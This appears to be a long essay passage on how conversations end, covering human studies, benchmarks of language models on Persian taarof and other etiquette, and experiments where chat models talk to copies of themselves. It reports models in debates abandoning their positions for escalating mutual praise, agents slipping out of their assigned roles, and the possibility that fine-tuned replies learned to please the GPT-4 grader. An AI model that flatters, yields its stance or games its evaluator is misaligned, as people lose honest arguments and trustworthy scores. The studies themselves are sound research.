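|---|---|---|
| Ended when the person wanted | 17% | 16% |
| Too long | 48% | 52% |
| Too short | 34% | 31% |
| Average gap between actual and desired length | 7 minutes (56% of the conversation) | 7 minutes (46%) |

In the laboratory study, about 2% of the conversations ended when both people wanted, and 30% when at least one did, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?*

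The headline figure of 2% follows almost entirely from the 16% in the table. If each person has a 16% chance of being satisfied, independently of the other, both will be satisfied in about 2.6% of conversations (0.16 × 0.16), and at least one in about 29%. The real pairs matched these figures closely, so having the same conversation apparently didn't help two people find an ending that suited them both.

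Mastroianni gives two reasons. First, the two people in a conversation wanted to stop at different times, on average ten minutes apart, or 68% of the length of the conversation. Second, people didn't know when their partner wanted to stop, and their guesses were off by nine minutes on average. They could compromise only if they knew each other's wishes, which they hide to avoid seeming rude.

The same courtesy can also end a conversation too early. The Harvard Gazette reports that in about 10% of the laboratory conversations, both people wanted to continue even though one of them had chosen to stop. Anna and Ben, for example, may stop talking because each thinks the other is busy.

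The researchers measured wishes and guesses but not people's reasons for hiding what they wanted, so politeness is a plausible explanation that they didn't test directly. Mastroianni suggests another, comparing a conversation to a highway that drivers can leave only at the exits. Someone who wants to leave in the middle of a friend's story has to wait for it to finish, unless they left at an earlier break, sooner than they wanted. This would make some conversations end at the wrong time even if both people were open about what they wanted. It also fits Schegloff and Sacks's observation that people place an "Okay" at the end of a topic.

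The conversation analysts Fasulo and Nomikou (2021), in *Only 2% of conversations end when we want them to*, take a more cheerful view of the result, arguing that people let conversations overrun out of politeness and reach a compromise that may suit neither of them but avoids offence. They have a point about the measurement, because closing routines take time. If Anna says "Okay" the moment she feels ready and the goodbyes take another minute, her conversation counts as too long. But closings like Crandall's are far too short to explain an average gap of seven minutes. "Compromise" also doesn't describe the results very well, since a compromise should fall between what the two people want, and in almost half of the laboratory conversations both people said the conversation was too long or both said it was too short.

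Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, asked whether the wish to leave might be a passing moment of boredom. Mastroianni's team checked this in a follow-up survey, and 91% of the people who had felt ready to leave said they kept feeling that way until the end. Schroeder also pointed out that leaving when one wants to can be a mistake, because people might have gained more by staying. The British Psychological Society's *Conversations with strangers remain enjoyable for much longer than we expect* provides some evidence for this, describing research in which people thought they would tire of talking sooner than they did.

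Ending a conversation at the wrong time did little harm in the laboratory. Participants rated their enjoyment at 5.41 out of 7 on average, and those who wanted to talk longer were as happy as those who thought the length was right. Those who found the conversation too long were less happy than both groups, so Mastroianni recommends leaving a little early. He acknowledges that the results might differ in other countries.

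### Reasons to go

A speaker can make leaving sound like a favour to the other person. In Schegloff and Sacks's recordings, a caller says "I'll let you go" and mentions not wanting to tie up the other person's phone. Someone who has received a call can remark that it must be costing the caller a lot of money. Another caller had heard at the start that the other person was watching the television series *Daktari*, and ended the call by letting her get back to it. Like the pitch-pot guest in the *Book of Rites*, who accepted his arrows out of obedience, these callers get what they want while deferring to someone else. The method can fail because a polite person may insist that they don't need the phone or don't mind missing the programme.

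"I gotta go" is firmer than "Okay". It doesn't invite a new subject, and a speaker can say it in the middle of a topic or even the other person's sentence. The speaker can add a reason, such as a crying baby, a burning dinner, a bus or another call. Because the reason comes from outside the conversation, it doesn't reflect on the other person. It also applies to only one of the two people, which settles who should end the conversation. People sometimes invent such reasons, as when a dinner guest claims to have a train to catch. A careful speaker can mention a reason at the start, for example by saying "I'm just leaving to see the doctor" before asking a question.

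Callers also ask "Are you busy?" or "Did I wake you?" before they say why they called, which lets the other person end the conversation at the start.

### Silence, hanging up and walking away

People who share a living room, an office or a car can stop talking without saying goodbye or otherwise closing the conversation. They stay together and may start again at any time, so a silence doesn't count as a missing turn or as the end of the conversation.

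Strangers find silence more awkward than friends do. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (2023) notes that people usually start speaking about a fifth of a second after the last speaker stops, and that observers often attribute long gaps between strangers to poor social skills. Two strangers may therefore keep talking just to avoid a pause. In one of Mastroianni's recordings, two women talked for the full 45 minutes, although their conversation about financial aid died away and one of them played with her coffee cup and remarked on how loud the cup was.

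Staying in a conversation out of politeness gets harder as people grow tired, hungry or late for something else. Leaving is probably also less rude after an hour than after two minutes. Eventually people find it easier to be a little rude than to stay, which is not true of the chat models that keep saying goodbye to each other.

Hanging up also ends a call whether or not the other person has finished. In person, someone can end a conversation by edging towards the door or turning to talk to somebody else. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a French-speaking visitor, Tom, who ended a conversation with a robot this way. He wished it a good day without any pre-closing to signal that he was about to leave. After about a second the robot asked whether he had to go, which was reasonable because he hadn't explained why he was leaving. Tom said yes, sorry, he had to go. Then he and his companion,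 Ana, stopped answering the robot or looking at it, talked to each other and left the room.

People who type to chatbots often leave without saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in only about 12% of those in each of two other sets of chatbot conversations. The rate rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in the most involved conversations. Perhaps people feel that they owe a goodbye to anything they have talked to for long enough, but the people who write the most messages may also be those who would say goodbye anyway.

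## Language models tested on taarof

Suppose a boss in Tehran gets up to pour some coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" A polite employee says no the first time, even if they want some. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models would do the same. It has 450 short scenes, and in each one the model plays one of two people and has to say the next line.

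### How a scene works

Each scene has six parts.

| Part | In the coffee scene |
|---|---|
| Place | An office in Iran |
| User's role | The boss |
| Model's role | An employee |
| Context | The boss gets up to pour some coffee |
| User's line | "Do you want some coffee?" |
| Expected answer | Decline at first, out of politeness |

The model gets everything except the expected answer. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then gets the model's reply along with the whole scene and the expected answer, and judges whether the reply meets the expectation. For example, "No, please don't trouble yourself" would pass, and "Yes, please, I'd love one" would fail. This requires no knowledge of Iran, because GPT-4 only compares the reply with the expected answer. The researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs on 94%.

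About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and it would be out of place in the rest. In one of those, the model plays a chief executive after a meeting, and an employee has brought everyone a traditional tea from the employee's own culture. The executive should try it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. A model that has learned only to decline drinks in Iran will get this scene wrong.

Sadr and colleagues took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote the original scenes themselves. GPT-4 then wrote two variations of each scene, changing the place or the roles but keeping the same expected answer, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the whole set. Because the 450 scenes come in groups of three similar ones, they provide less independent evidence than 450 unrelated scenes would.

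### Five models and three groups of people

The researchers tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small version of Llama 3, and Dorna, the same Llama model with further training on Persian. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores below are from an older generation. For comparison, 33 people responded to 30 of the scenes. A third were native Persian speakers, a third were heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language), and a third were not Iranian.

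| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models' high scores in the right-hand column don't show that they knew when to leave taarof out. Someone who had never heard of taarof and accepted whatever was offered would get most of those scenes right. The non-Iranians did about as well as the models on those scenes, and about as badly on the scenes that called for taarof. The simplest explanation is that the models applied ordinary English-speaking manners to Iranian scenes.

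Those manners sometimes lead to the right answer by accident, because many people outside Iran also play down praise or insist on paying the bill. All five models did best on gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also ask people to refuse a gift at first, so models have been exposed to the custom in several languages. Compliments and requests were the hardest topics.

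A model's reply can sound polite and still not follow taarof. The researchers ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by how polite it sounds. It rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same replies met the Persian expectation. For example, when a co-worker offered some lunch, one reply was "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." A developer who checked only the politeness score would miss many of these failures.

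The language of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on the scenes that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, Llama 3 almost 13 and Dorna 11. Naming the country had less effect. Deleting "in Iran" from the English prompts barely changed the scores of the three larger models, though Llama 3 lost almost 12 points and Dorna between four and five.

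Some of the passes are also doubtful, because a model can give roughly the right answer for the wrong reason. In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender, GPT-4o scored 43.6% when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a gap of similar size. GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because men customarily pay, although nobody had told it that its character was a man. When a female co-worker offered it lunch, it replied that sharing food would be inappropriate, "especially given our genders". The expected answer also declines the lunch, but a ritual refusal has to leave room for a second offer, and this reply would discourage most co-workers from making one.

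### Teaching Llama 3 to decline

Sadr and colleagues then tried three methods of teaching taarof to Llama 3. They set aside 105 scenes for testing, keeping each family of variations together so that the model would not train on a near copy of a test scene.

The simplest method was to put 12 worked examples into the prompt, one for each topic, without changing the model. The second was *supervised fine-tuning*, or further training on good sample replies. The third was *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of good and bad replies to the same scene and adjusts the model to favour the good one.

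| Llama 3 on the test scenes | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference training | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Twelve examples raised the model's score by 20 points, so it could already produce a good deal of taarof and had mostly lacked a cue to do so.

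Scores in the right-hand column rose under both kinds of training. They would have fallen if the model had learned to refuse or insist needlessly, so the test shows no sign of that. The evidence is weak, though, because the percentages imply that the column covers only 27 test scenes. The preference-trained model got 19 of them right, and the untrained model got 17. On the scenes used for training, the same score fell from 86.6% to 85.7%, a difference of about one scene.

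Supervised fine-tuning reached 93.5% on its training scenes but only 59.0% on new ones, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to the training scenes. Preference training reached 68.4% on the training scenes and 79.5% on new ones. Models don't normally do better on cases they have never seen, and luck may have helped, since only 78 test scenes call for taarof. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model had caught up with native speakers, who scored 81.8%. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and then graded the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to write replies that GPT-4 rates highly.

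The replies varied in quality. In one scene, a friend offers to buy the popcorn at a cinema. Before training, Llama 3 proposed splitting the cost. After preference training, it insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home", a polite thing to say in Iran but wrong for a cinema. GPT-4 marked this reply as a pass. In another scene, the model plays a child whom an elderly man offers some strawberries. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 still accepted immediately.

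### Approving of both the custom and the breach

Someone who knows taarof should also notice when others get it wrong. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, tested whether language models do, using DivanBench, a set of 315 questions in Persian about 81 customs and superstitions. One of its seven categories is etiquette, which includes taarof, fights over the bill and letting older people through a door first.

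The most useful part of the test is its paired scenes. In one scene, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering and all the younger people stand up. In the other, they stay seated because they are comfortable, and greet her warmly. After each scene, the model has to answer whether the people acted according to Persian tradition. The correct answer is yes for the first scene and no for the second. The test needs both kinds because a model that always answers yes would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

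The seven models were all fairly small, and anyone can download them. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, and a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of scene apart would score about zero there.

| Model | Approved the custom | Failed to reject the breach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 57% | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 69% | 23 |
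| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| Dorna 2 8B | 91% | 70% | 21 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| Aya 8B | 57% | 62% | −5 |

Most of the models approved nearly every scene involving a Persian custom. Qwen 2 barely distinguished scenes that followed the custom from scenes that broke it, and Aya did slightly worse than chance. Llama 3.1 was the only model that leaned toward answering no, and it also distinguished the two kinds of scene best.

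Dorna 2 is Llama 3.1 with further training on Persian text, so the difference between the two rows shows the effect of that training. The model approved of many more customs afterwards, but also of many more breaches, and on balance it became worse at telling them apart. Sakhaeirad and colleagues think this happened because Persian writers mostly mention their traditions with approval, so a word like *taarof* is enough to make the model approve. That is plausible, but they did not check it against the training text, and one pair of models is limited evidence.

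They also found that the models averaged 77% on multiple-choice questions of fact and 55% on questions that apply a custom to a situation. Knowing what taarof is seems to be easier than knowing when to do it. But the two sets also cover different subjects, so some of the gap may arise because the second set is harder.

DivanBench has no separate score for taarof and no human scores. The researchers wrote the questions from their own experience of Iranian life, and no outside panel checked them. This matters because they describe a strict rule in which a guest refuses twice and accepts the third offer. Koutlaki and Beeman, who recorded real conversations, found the number of refusals much less fixed, so accepting the second offer might break the benchmark's rule but still be acceptable to Iranians.

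### Newer models and other languages

Models released in 2025 still had trouble with Iranian social norms. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on short questions in Persian that required written answers instead of multiple choice, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82% on everyday facts about Iran but 42% on 535 questions about social norms. On the same norms questions, GPT-5 also scored 42%, and DeepSeek V3, one of the models in TaarofBench, scored 44%.

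These scores are probably too low. Each question about norms has a single reference answer, so a model that gives a different but equally polite response may get no credit, and there is no human score for comparison. Iranmanesh and colleagues also report a second measure, based on how close the answer is in meaning to the reference. On the norm questions, it is exactly five points above the score from GPT-5 for 14 of the 15 models. Two independent measures would hardly ever differ by the same amount so consistently, so the second adds little confidence. The questions are about what people do in a given place, such as haggling in a bazaar, and the model does not have to take part in a taarof exchange.

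In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected customs from the 22 countries of the Arab League and tested language models on them. Their 200 topics include refusing food or tea, who enters a door first, and the ritual of refusing a gift until the giver offers it again. Most of the multiple-choice questions have four options: the right behaviour for the country, its opposite, and two customs from other countries.

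| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.3% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 73.7% |

All four models did a little better in English, whereas the models in TaarofBench did far better in Persian. Both results can be true because the tasks differ. Picking the right custom from a list takes knowledge, which a model can apply in any language it reads well. A model speaking as an Iranian employee must also produce the custom unprompted, and the language of the conversation seems to help with that. For the same reason, a score near 80% doesn't mean that these models would decline a gift if offered one. Liang and colleagues give no separate figure for the refusal ritual.

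The evidence on Japanese is weaker, and it concerns indirect refusals, which are usually sincere. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested one small Japanese model on refusals such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little…"). A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers identified the kind of situation in the prompt with 95% accuracy, but the model's preferred reply changed with the situation in only 43% of the items. Braun attributes the mismatch to the test items, in which politeness varied with the length of the reply, so neither figure is strong evidence of what the model has learned.

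Chatbots also make sincere refusals, mostly when they turn down requests, and they do it bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models refused explicitly in 90% of cases, never hedged, and explained before refusing only 3% of the time. In Su's Mandarin role-plays, a quick, flat "no" was more often said out of politeness than meant sincerely. Su studied offers and invitations rather than requests, so the comparison is loose. Still, a listener who relied on that cue might mistake a chatbot's firmest refusal for a polite gesture and ask again.

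### What a single turn leaves out

Every scene in TaarofBench stops after one reply. When the boss offers coffee, the expected answer is to decline at first and accept later, but the test covers only whether a model joins the ritual by declining, not whether it would ever accept. Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that longer exchanges would test more. Sakhaeirad and colleagues point out that taarof involves counting rounds and telling ritual from sincerity over several turns, but their questions only describe such exchanges. Liang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

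One scene in TaarofBench comes close to testing how a contest of politeness ends. The model plays a guest who is full and has already declined chocolate a couple of times. The host says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." The model is now expected to accept, even if the guest doesn't intend to eat the chocolate. This is the same token acceptance as the small bite at a Chinese dinner. One of the non-Iranian participants answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" That answer fails by the benchmark's standard, even though the guest really is full.

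The chocolate scene also suggests an easy way to improve the test. Researchers could run the coffee scene four times, stating in the context that the employee has refused zero, one, two or three times so far. A model that has learned the ritual should switch from declining to accepting at some point, while a model that has only learned to decline would get the first version right and the last one wrong.

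Without such a test, a model could score high by declining every offer and repeating its own offers whenever they are declined. It would pass the coffee scene as a guest, and as a host it would insist as an Iranian host should. But two copies playing boss and employee would get stuck like Anna and Ben at the door.

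## Chat models that cannot stop saying goodbye

Researchers can let two copies of a language model talk to each other to see what it does without a task. In this *self-conversation*, the copies get little or no instruction, perhaps only a line telling them they can discuss anything. Software passes each copy's message to the other as if a user had sent it, and stops at a preset limit, often 30 turns.

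When a chat model talks to a copy of itself, neither copy can leave the conversation. If one writes "goodbye", the other has to respond, and even a blank message triggers another turn. Schegloff and Sacks showed that people end a conversation by reaching a point where neither owes the other a turn. The two copies can't reach that point, so they keep replying until the software stops.

### Gratitude, Sanskrit and an exit

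The best-known results come from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a long report on the model's behavior in tests that Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. When copies of the model talked to each other, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They then thanked and praised each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most were exchanging spiritual or poetic lines, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation and "eternal" about 54 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls "spirals of gratitude" as the conversations moved from philosophy to bliss.

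Anthropic named the end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor state* is a kind of talk that a model's long conversations tend to drift into and stay in, wherever they start. Claude Opus 4 also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a task or a role to play.

Some later accounts make the drift sound more regular than it was. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations reached symbolic communication. Anthropic gave that figure for the philosophical discussion at the start, and wrote only "most" for the spiritual ending.

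Anthropic also gave the copies a way to end the conversation at any time, which they used after about seven turns on average. These conversations still contained philosophy and a lot of thanks, but they typically came to a natural close before any Sanskrit or silence. If that average is a fair guide, roughly the last three quarters of a 30-turn conversation took place after the copies would have left.

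One weakness of this comparison is that telling a model it may end a conversation could itself prompt it to do so. But Claude Opus 4 used the exit selectively. Anthropic ran conversations between the model and 850 simulated users, again with an exit, and counted how many it ended before the seventh turn. It rarely left users who wanted help with code or legal questions, and most often left those who asked for harmful or sexual content. The model could also close a conversation well when the software let it. With one abusive user, it offered a fresh start, wrote that continuing this way would not be productive for either of them, and ended the conversation.

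### Different models, different endings

Claude's conversations ended differently a year later. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. Researchers had each model talk to a copy of itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, using various wordings of an instruction to act freely.

| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
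| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity signs and celebratory emojis | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emojis sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emojis sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about whether the model had experiences at all, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself. Claude Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emojis per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

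None of these models could end the conversation, which explains why they kept talking but not what they talked about. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to work on together. According to Anthropic, this structure faded within a few turns, and the copies then either signalled that the conversation should end or began repeating themselves.

It is less clear how the newest models behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on self-conversations.

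### One goodbye, turn by turn

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether they were only performing their uncertainty, wrote a sonnet about it together, and then tried to end the conversation. Their goodbye can be compared with the phone call between Crandall and his listener, leaving out the afterthought that made the listener close twice.

| Stage | Crandall's phone call | Two copies of Mythos Preview |
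|---|---|---|
| The topic runs out | The caller has the price she asked about | The copies have written their sonnet |
| One side passes | "Okay, thank you" | A handshake emoji |
| The other side passes | "Okay dear" | A handshake, thanks and a promise not to answer again |
| First goodbye | "Bye bye" | A handshake, more thanks and acceptance of the last word |
| Second goodbye | Crandall says it back | A turtle emoji |
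| Afterwards | They hang up | More emojis and more goodbyes |

In every row but the last, the copies behave much like the people. They close the conversation properly, by the standards of a phone call, when they wait for a topic to finish, bring up nothing new, and give each other a chance to continue.

The two copies even negotiate a way to end. One writes that "if another symbol comes, I'll let it be the last word", which is like holding the door. The other calls this "a real gift" and accepts: "Letting this be the last word, then." An offer accepted with thanks would have been enough to get Anna and Ben through the door without either being rude.

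The turtle comes next, and it refers to a line the copies had planned for their sonnet. If the excerpt leaves out no turns, the turtle came from the copy that had just promised not to answer. That copy could not keep its promise, because the software ran it again as soon as the other copy accepted the last word.

When Crandall says "bye bye", he completes an adjacency pair, so no further reply is needed. This human routine breaks down when a model talks to a copy of itself, because the software delivers the second goodbye to the first copy as a new user message. That message needs a reply, so the second half of one pair becomes the first half of the next. No choice of words can prevent this, and a warmer goodbye gives the other copy more to respond to.

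Farewells can therefore take up much of a conversation. When one released model talked with itself, they filled 30 to 50% of the turns, shrinking from paragraphs to sentences, then single words, and finally punctuation.

### Blank messages and closed laptops

After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had discussed self-awareness at length, one wrote that they had reached a natural end, and the other agreed. They then exchanged several blank messages, the closest a model can come to saying nothing. One of them remarked that trading silences was another form of the same loop. The other agreed that even their silence had become a performance, and they said goodbye again.

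Each blank message counted as a turn, unlike a silence between two people in a car, because the other copy received it and had to answer. The remark reopened the conversation, as a "Hello?" reopened a phone call in one of Schegloff and Sacks's recordings.

One could also count the blank messages as a success, because the copies had stopped talking and only the software carried on. On this view, a 30-turn transcript that ends in 15 blank messages is a 15-turn conversation, and it is misleading to say that the model couldn't stop. This objection is weaker for Mythos Preview, whose copies more often filled the remaining turns with sentences about ending.

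Announcing a departure doesn't end the conversation either. When researchers asked one copy of Claude to take the role of a human user, it played a bored office worker with a spreadsheet to finish. After the two copies exchanged hearts and goodbyes, the office worker announced that the laptop was closing. Closing a real laptop would have stopped a person from typing, but the copy had only written about doing so, and the software delivered its message to the other copy.

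Anthropic saw a related problem in informal tests where a user repeatedly sent only "hi". Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies began to sound irritated. It warned that it would stop responding, but the closest it could come was to answer the next "hi" with "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the greetings as a sort of meditation and kept inviting the user to move on.

Anthropic studied this more systematically with Mythos Preview. For about seven turns, the model's replies commented on the strange pattern. The model then chose a way to fill the time, usually a story, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns, often towards a climax at a round number. One story had a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Some replies encouraged the user to say "hi" again, while others tried to get a different message. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi".

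These exchanges show that a chat model can get stuck at the beginning of a conversation as well as at the end, though they aren't contests of politeness, because neither side is giving way to the other. A greeting calls for a greeting in return, but most people would have stopped replying by the fifth "hi".

### Beyond Claude

Other companies' models have end states of their own. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, published in November, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models talk to a copy of itself five times. Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and lasted 60 messages. A language model then assigned each conversation to one of six phases, from getting started to "symbolic compression", in which messages shrink to a few repeated words or signs. The researchers counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss.

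Four models reached bliss in the first half of the conversation and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one example, both copies of Gemini ended by sending the single word "Presence" in brackets. Copies of DeepSeek settled on variations of "We met." So the state is not limited to Claude or to models from 2025.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no spiritual bliss from the 4.5 generation onward, but the two groups probably counted different things. Anthropic looked for capitals, infinity signs and celebratory emojis. Lopez-Sola and colleagues knew that conversations winding down into farewells also produce short, repeated messages, so they counted a conversation as symbolic compression only if it had spent several consecutive stretches in the fourth phase or later before the final block of identical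 messages.

The fourth phase, however, is the emergence of gratitude, so two copies that thank each other for long enough and then trail off can pass this test. The printed ending for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains lines about "profound gratitude and peaceful silence", the word "Complete", and thanks for an extraordinary journey. A reader could fairly call this either bliss or a very long goodbye. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, so it classified its own conversations along with the others.

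The models that didn't reach bliss got stuck in different ways. Copies of Grok 4.3 invented a court case about a flood and followed it through one hearing after another, starting each message with nearly the same words. In one conversation, copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth together and ended up offering to help each other turn it into a formatted PDF.

When copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, were free to discuss any topic, they tended to draw up frameworks and rules and then issue revised versions of them. Researchers tried a prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers and decision trees and asked for a natural conversation, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching system for choosing a ten-minute activity. These conversations didn't end either, but they contained few farewells.

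Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but only on questionnaires and safety questions, not in self-conversations.

### Debates that turn into thanks

A debate should be unlikely to become a contest of politeness, because the two sides are supposed to disagree. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and medical marijuana, for 20 turns each. One side had to support a statement and the other oppose it, and both received reasons for their position. Some debates were between copies of one model and others between different models.

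Another language model scored each message. Average agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the final ones, while rebuttals became less than half as common. The scorer also estimated how much of each message was social filler that added nothing to the argument. This share started at 1 to 3% for every model compared and rose to 51% for GPT-4o mini and 43% for Gemini Flash Lite, but only 11% for Grok 4.1.

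Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms. Gemini's first reply praised a thoughtful counterpoint, and GPT-4o mini thanked it and praised its openness. Soon each was calling the other's commitment or dedication inspiring, in almost the same words every time. Ko and Geiping call this an "affiliative loop", in which the debate moves forward "by reciprocal validation" and no longer by evidence.

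The exchange resembles the contest over thanks between Anna and Ben, except that the models accepted each compliment and returned a slightly larger one. A modest person who hears that their dedication is inspiring might protest, which at least gives the other person something to argue against. The debate had no judge or vote to signal when to stop, and the models still had several turns left after they ran out of disagreement.

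A model can notice and name such a loop without ending it. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked whether they had really tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised the question as a critical insight and agreed, which continued the pattern Haiku had questioned. In a debate with another copy of itself, Haiku wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern".

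Models also influence each other unequally. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's final message moved from its usual endpoint with its own copy towards its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Haiku's partners picked up some of its habits, including phrases for ending a conversation. Differences between the models could decide whose habits took over the conversation, but they did not bring either model closer to ending it, whereas a difference between two people at a door usually settles who goes first.

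The study offers weaker evidence that each model has its own attractor. Ko and Geiping converted every final message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. They computed a separation score, S, for each model. The numerator of S is the average squared distance between the model's final messages and those of the nearest other model. The denominator, W₁, is the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. Every score was above 1, which they take as a sign that the models end in separate regions.

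This score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second (W₂), plus the squared distance between their centres (D²). Dividing by W₁ gives:

S = 1 + (W₂ + D²)/W₁

Two models whose final messages were scattered in the same way around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models compared here scored lower. A score just above 1 doesn't show that two regions are separate, though a low score doesn't prove that they overlap either, because W₂ may be small. The repeated runs are more convincing, because when the researchers ran some of the debates three times, the conversations ended in similar regions. Conversations also drifted apart by model when the copies had no sides to defend.

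### Politeness or repetition

Language models can get stuck even when they haven't been trained to be polite. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B. Neither had gone through post-training, so they only continued text. Each model received only the other's latest output, with no instructions, and produced at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn. The researchers started 50 exchanges with sentences from novels, news reports, scientific papers and other sources, and each model then took 25 turns.

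The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 exchanges fell into repetition. One began with the atmosphere of train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with a sentence about liking to go to the local grocery store, repeated for the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. The models in this exchange were continuing each other's pattern, without any offers, thanks or refusals.

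Many of the chat models' endings look similar on the page, so repetition alone doesn't make an exchange a contest of politeness. In a deference loop, each side has something to yield, even if it is only the last word, and one side can end the loop by accepting what the other yields. Ben can end the contest by going through the door first, but a list of errands offers neither model anything to accept that would end it.

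Mythos Preview's goodbyes are the clearest case by this test. The copies offer each other the last word, and one of them accepts it. That would ordinarily have ended the conversation, so the loop's length is due more to the software than to excessive courtesy.

The mutual praise in the school uniform debate is partly a contest of politeness. Each model praises the other, as Leech's rule requires, but neither plays itself down, and it is hard to say what accepting the praise would settle. Claude Opus 4's spiritual conversations go through a similar exchange of gratitude, but by the time the copies are sending each other spirals, neither is yielding anything, and the exchange is closer to two people chanting together. Grok's flood case and the list of errands are both repetition, though the flood case adds new details.

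Mirroring can also be mistaken for courtesy. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) found that agents in longer conversations sometimes drop their assigned role and take on their partner's. An agent playing a customer may appear to be giving way to the seller when it has only slipped into the seller's role.

A single conversation can also change from one kind of loop into another. Researchers asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. One asked what kind of climbing the other did, and at what level, so that it could tailor its advice. The other replied that it didn't climb, but would gladly tailor a plan if its partner answered the same questions. Both were trying to be the helper, but neither had anything to be helped with. This is an almost pure contest of politeness, and either copy could have ended it by making up a problem, such as a bad shoulder, and asking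 for advice.

Neither copy ended the conversation. They moved on to why climbing gyms grade their routes differently, and polished a short remark about it that a climber could make to a stranger. They shortened the remark, approved it and sent it back. By the end, they had no help left to offer and were repeating the same few words to each other.

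## Working agents that keep thanking each other

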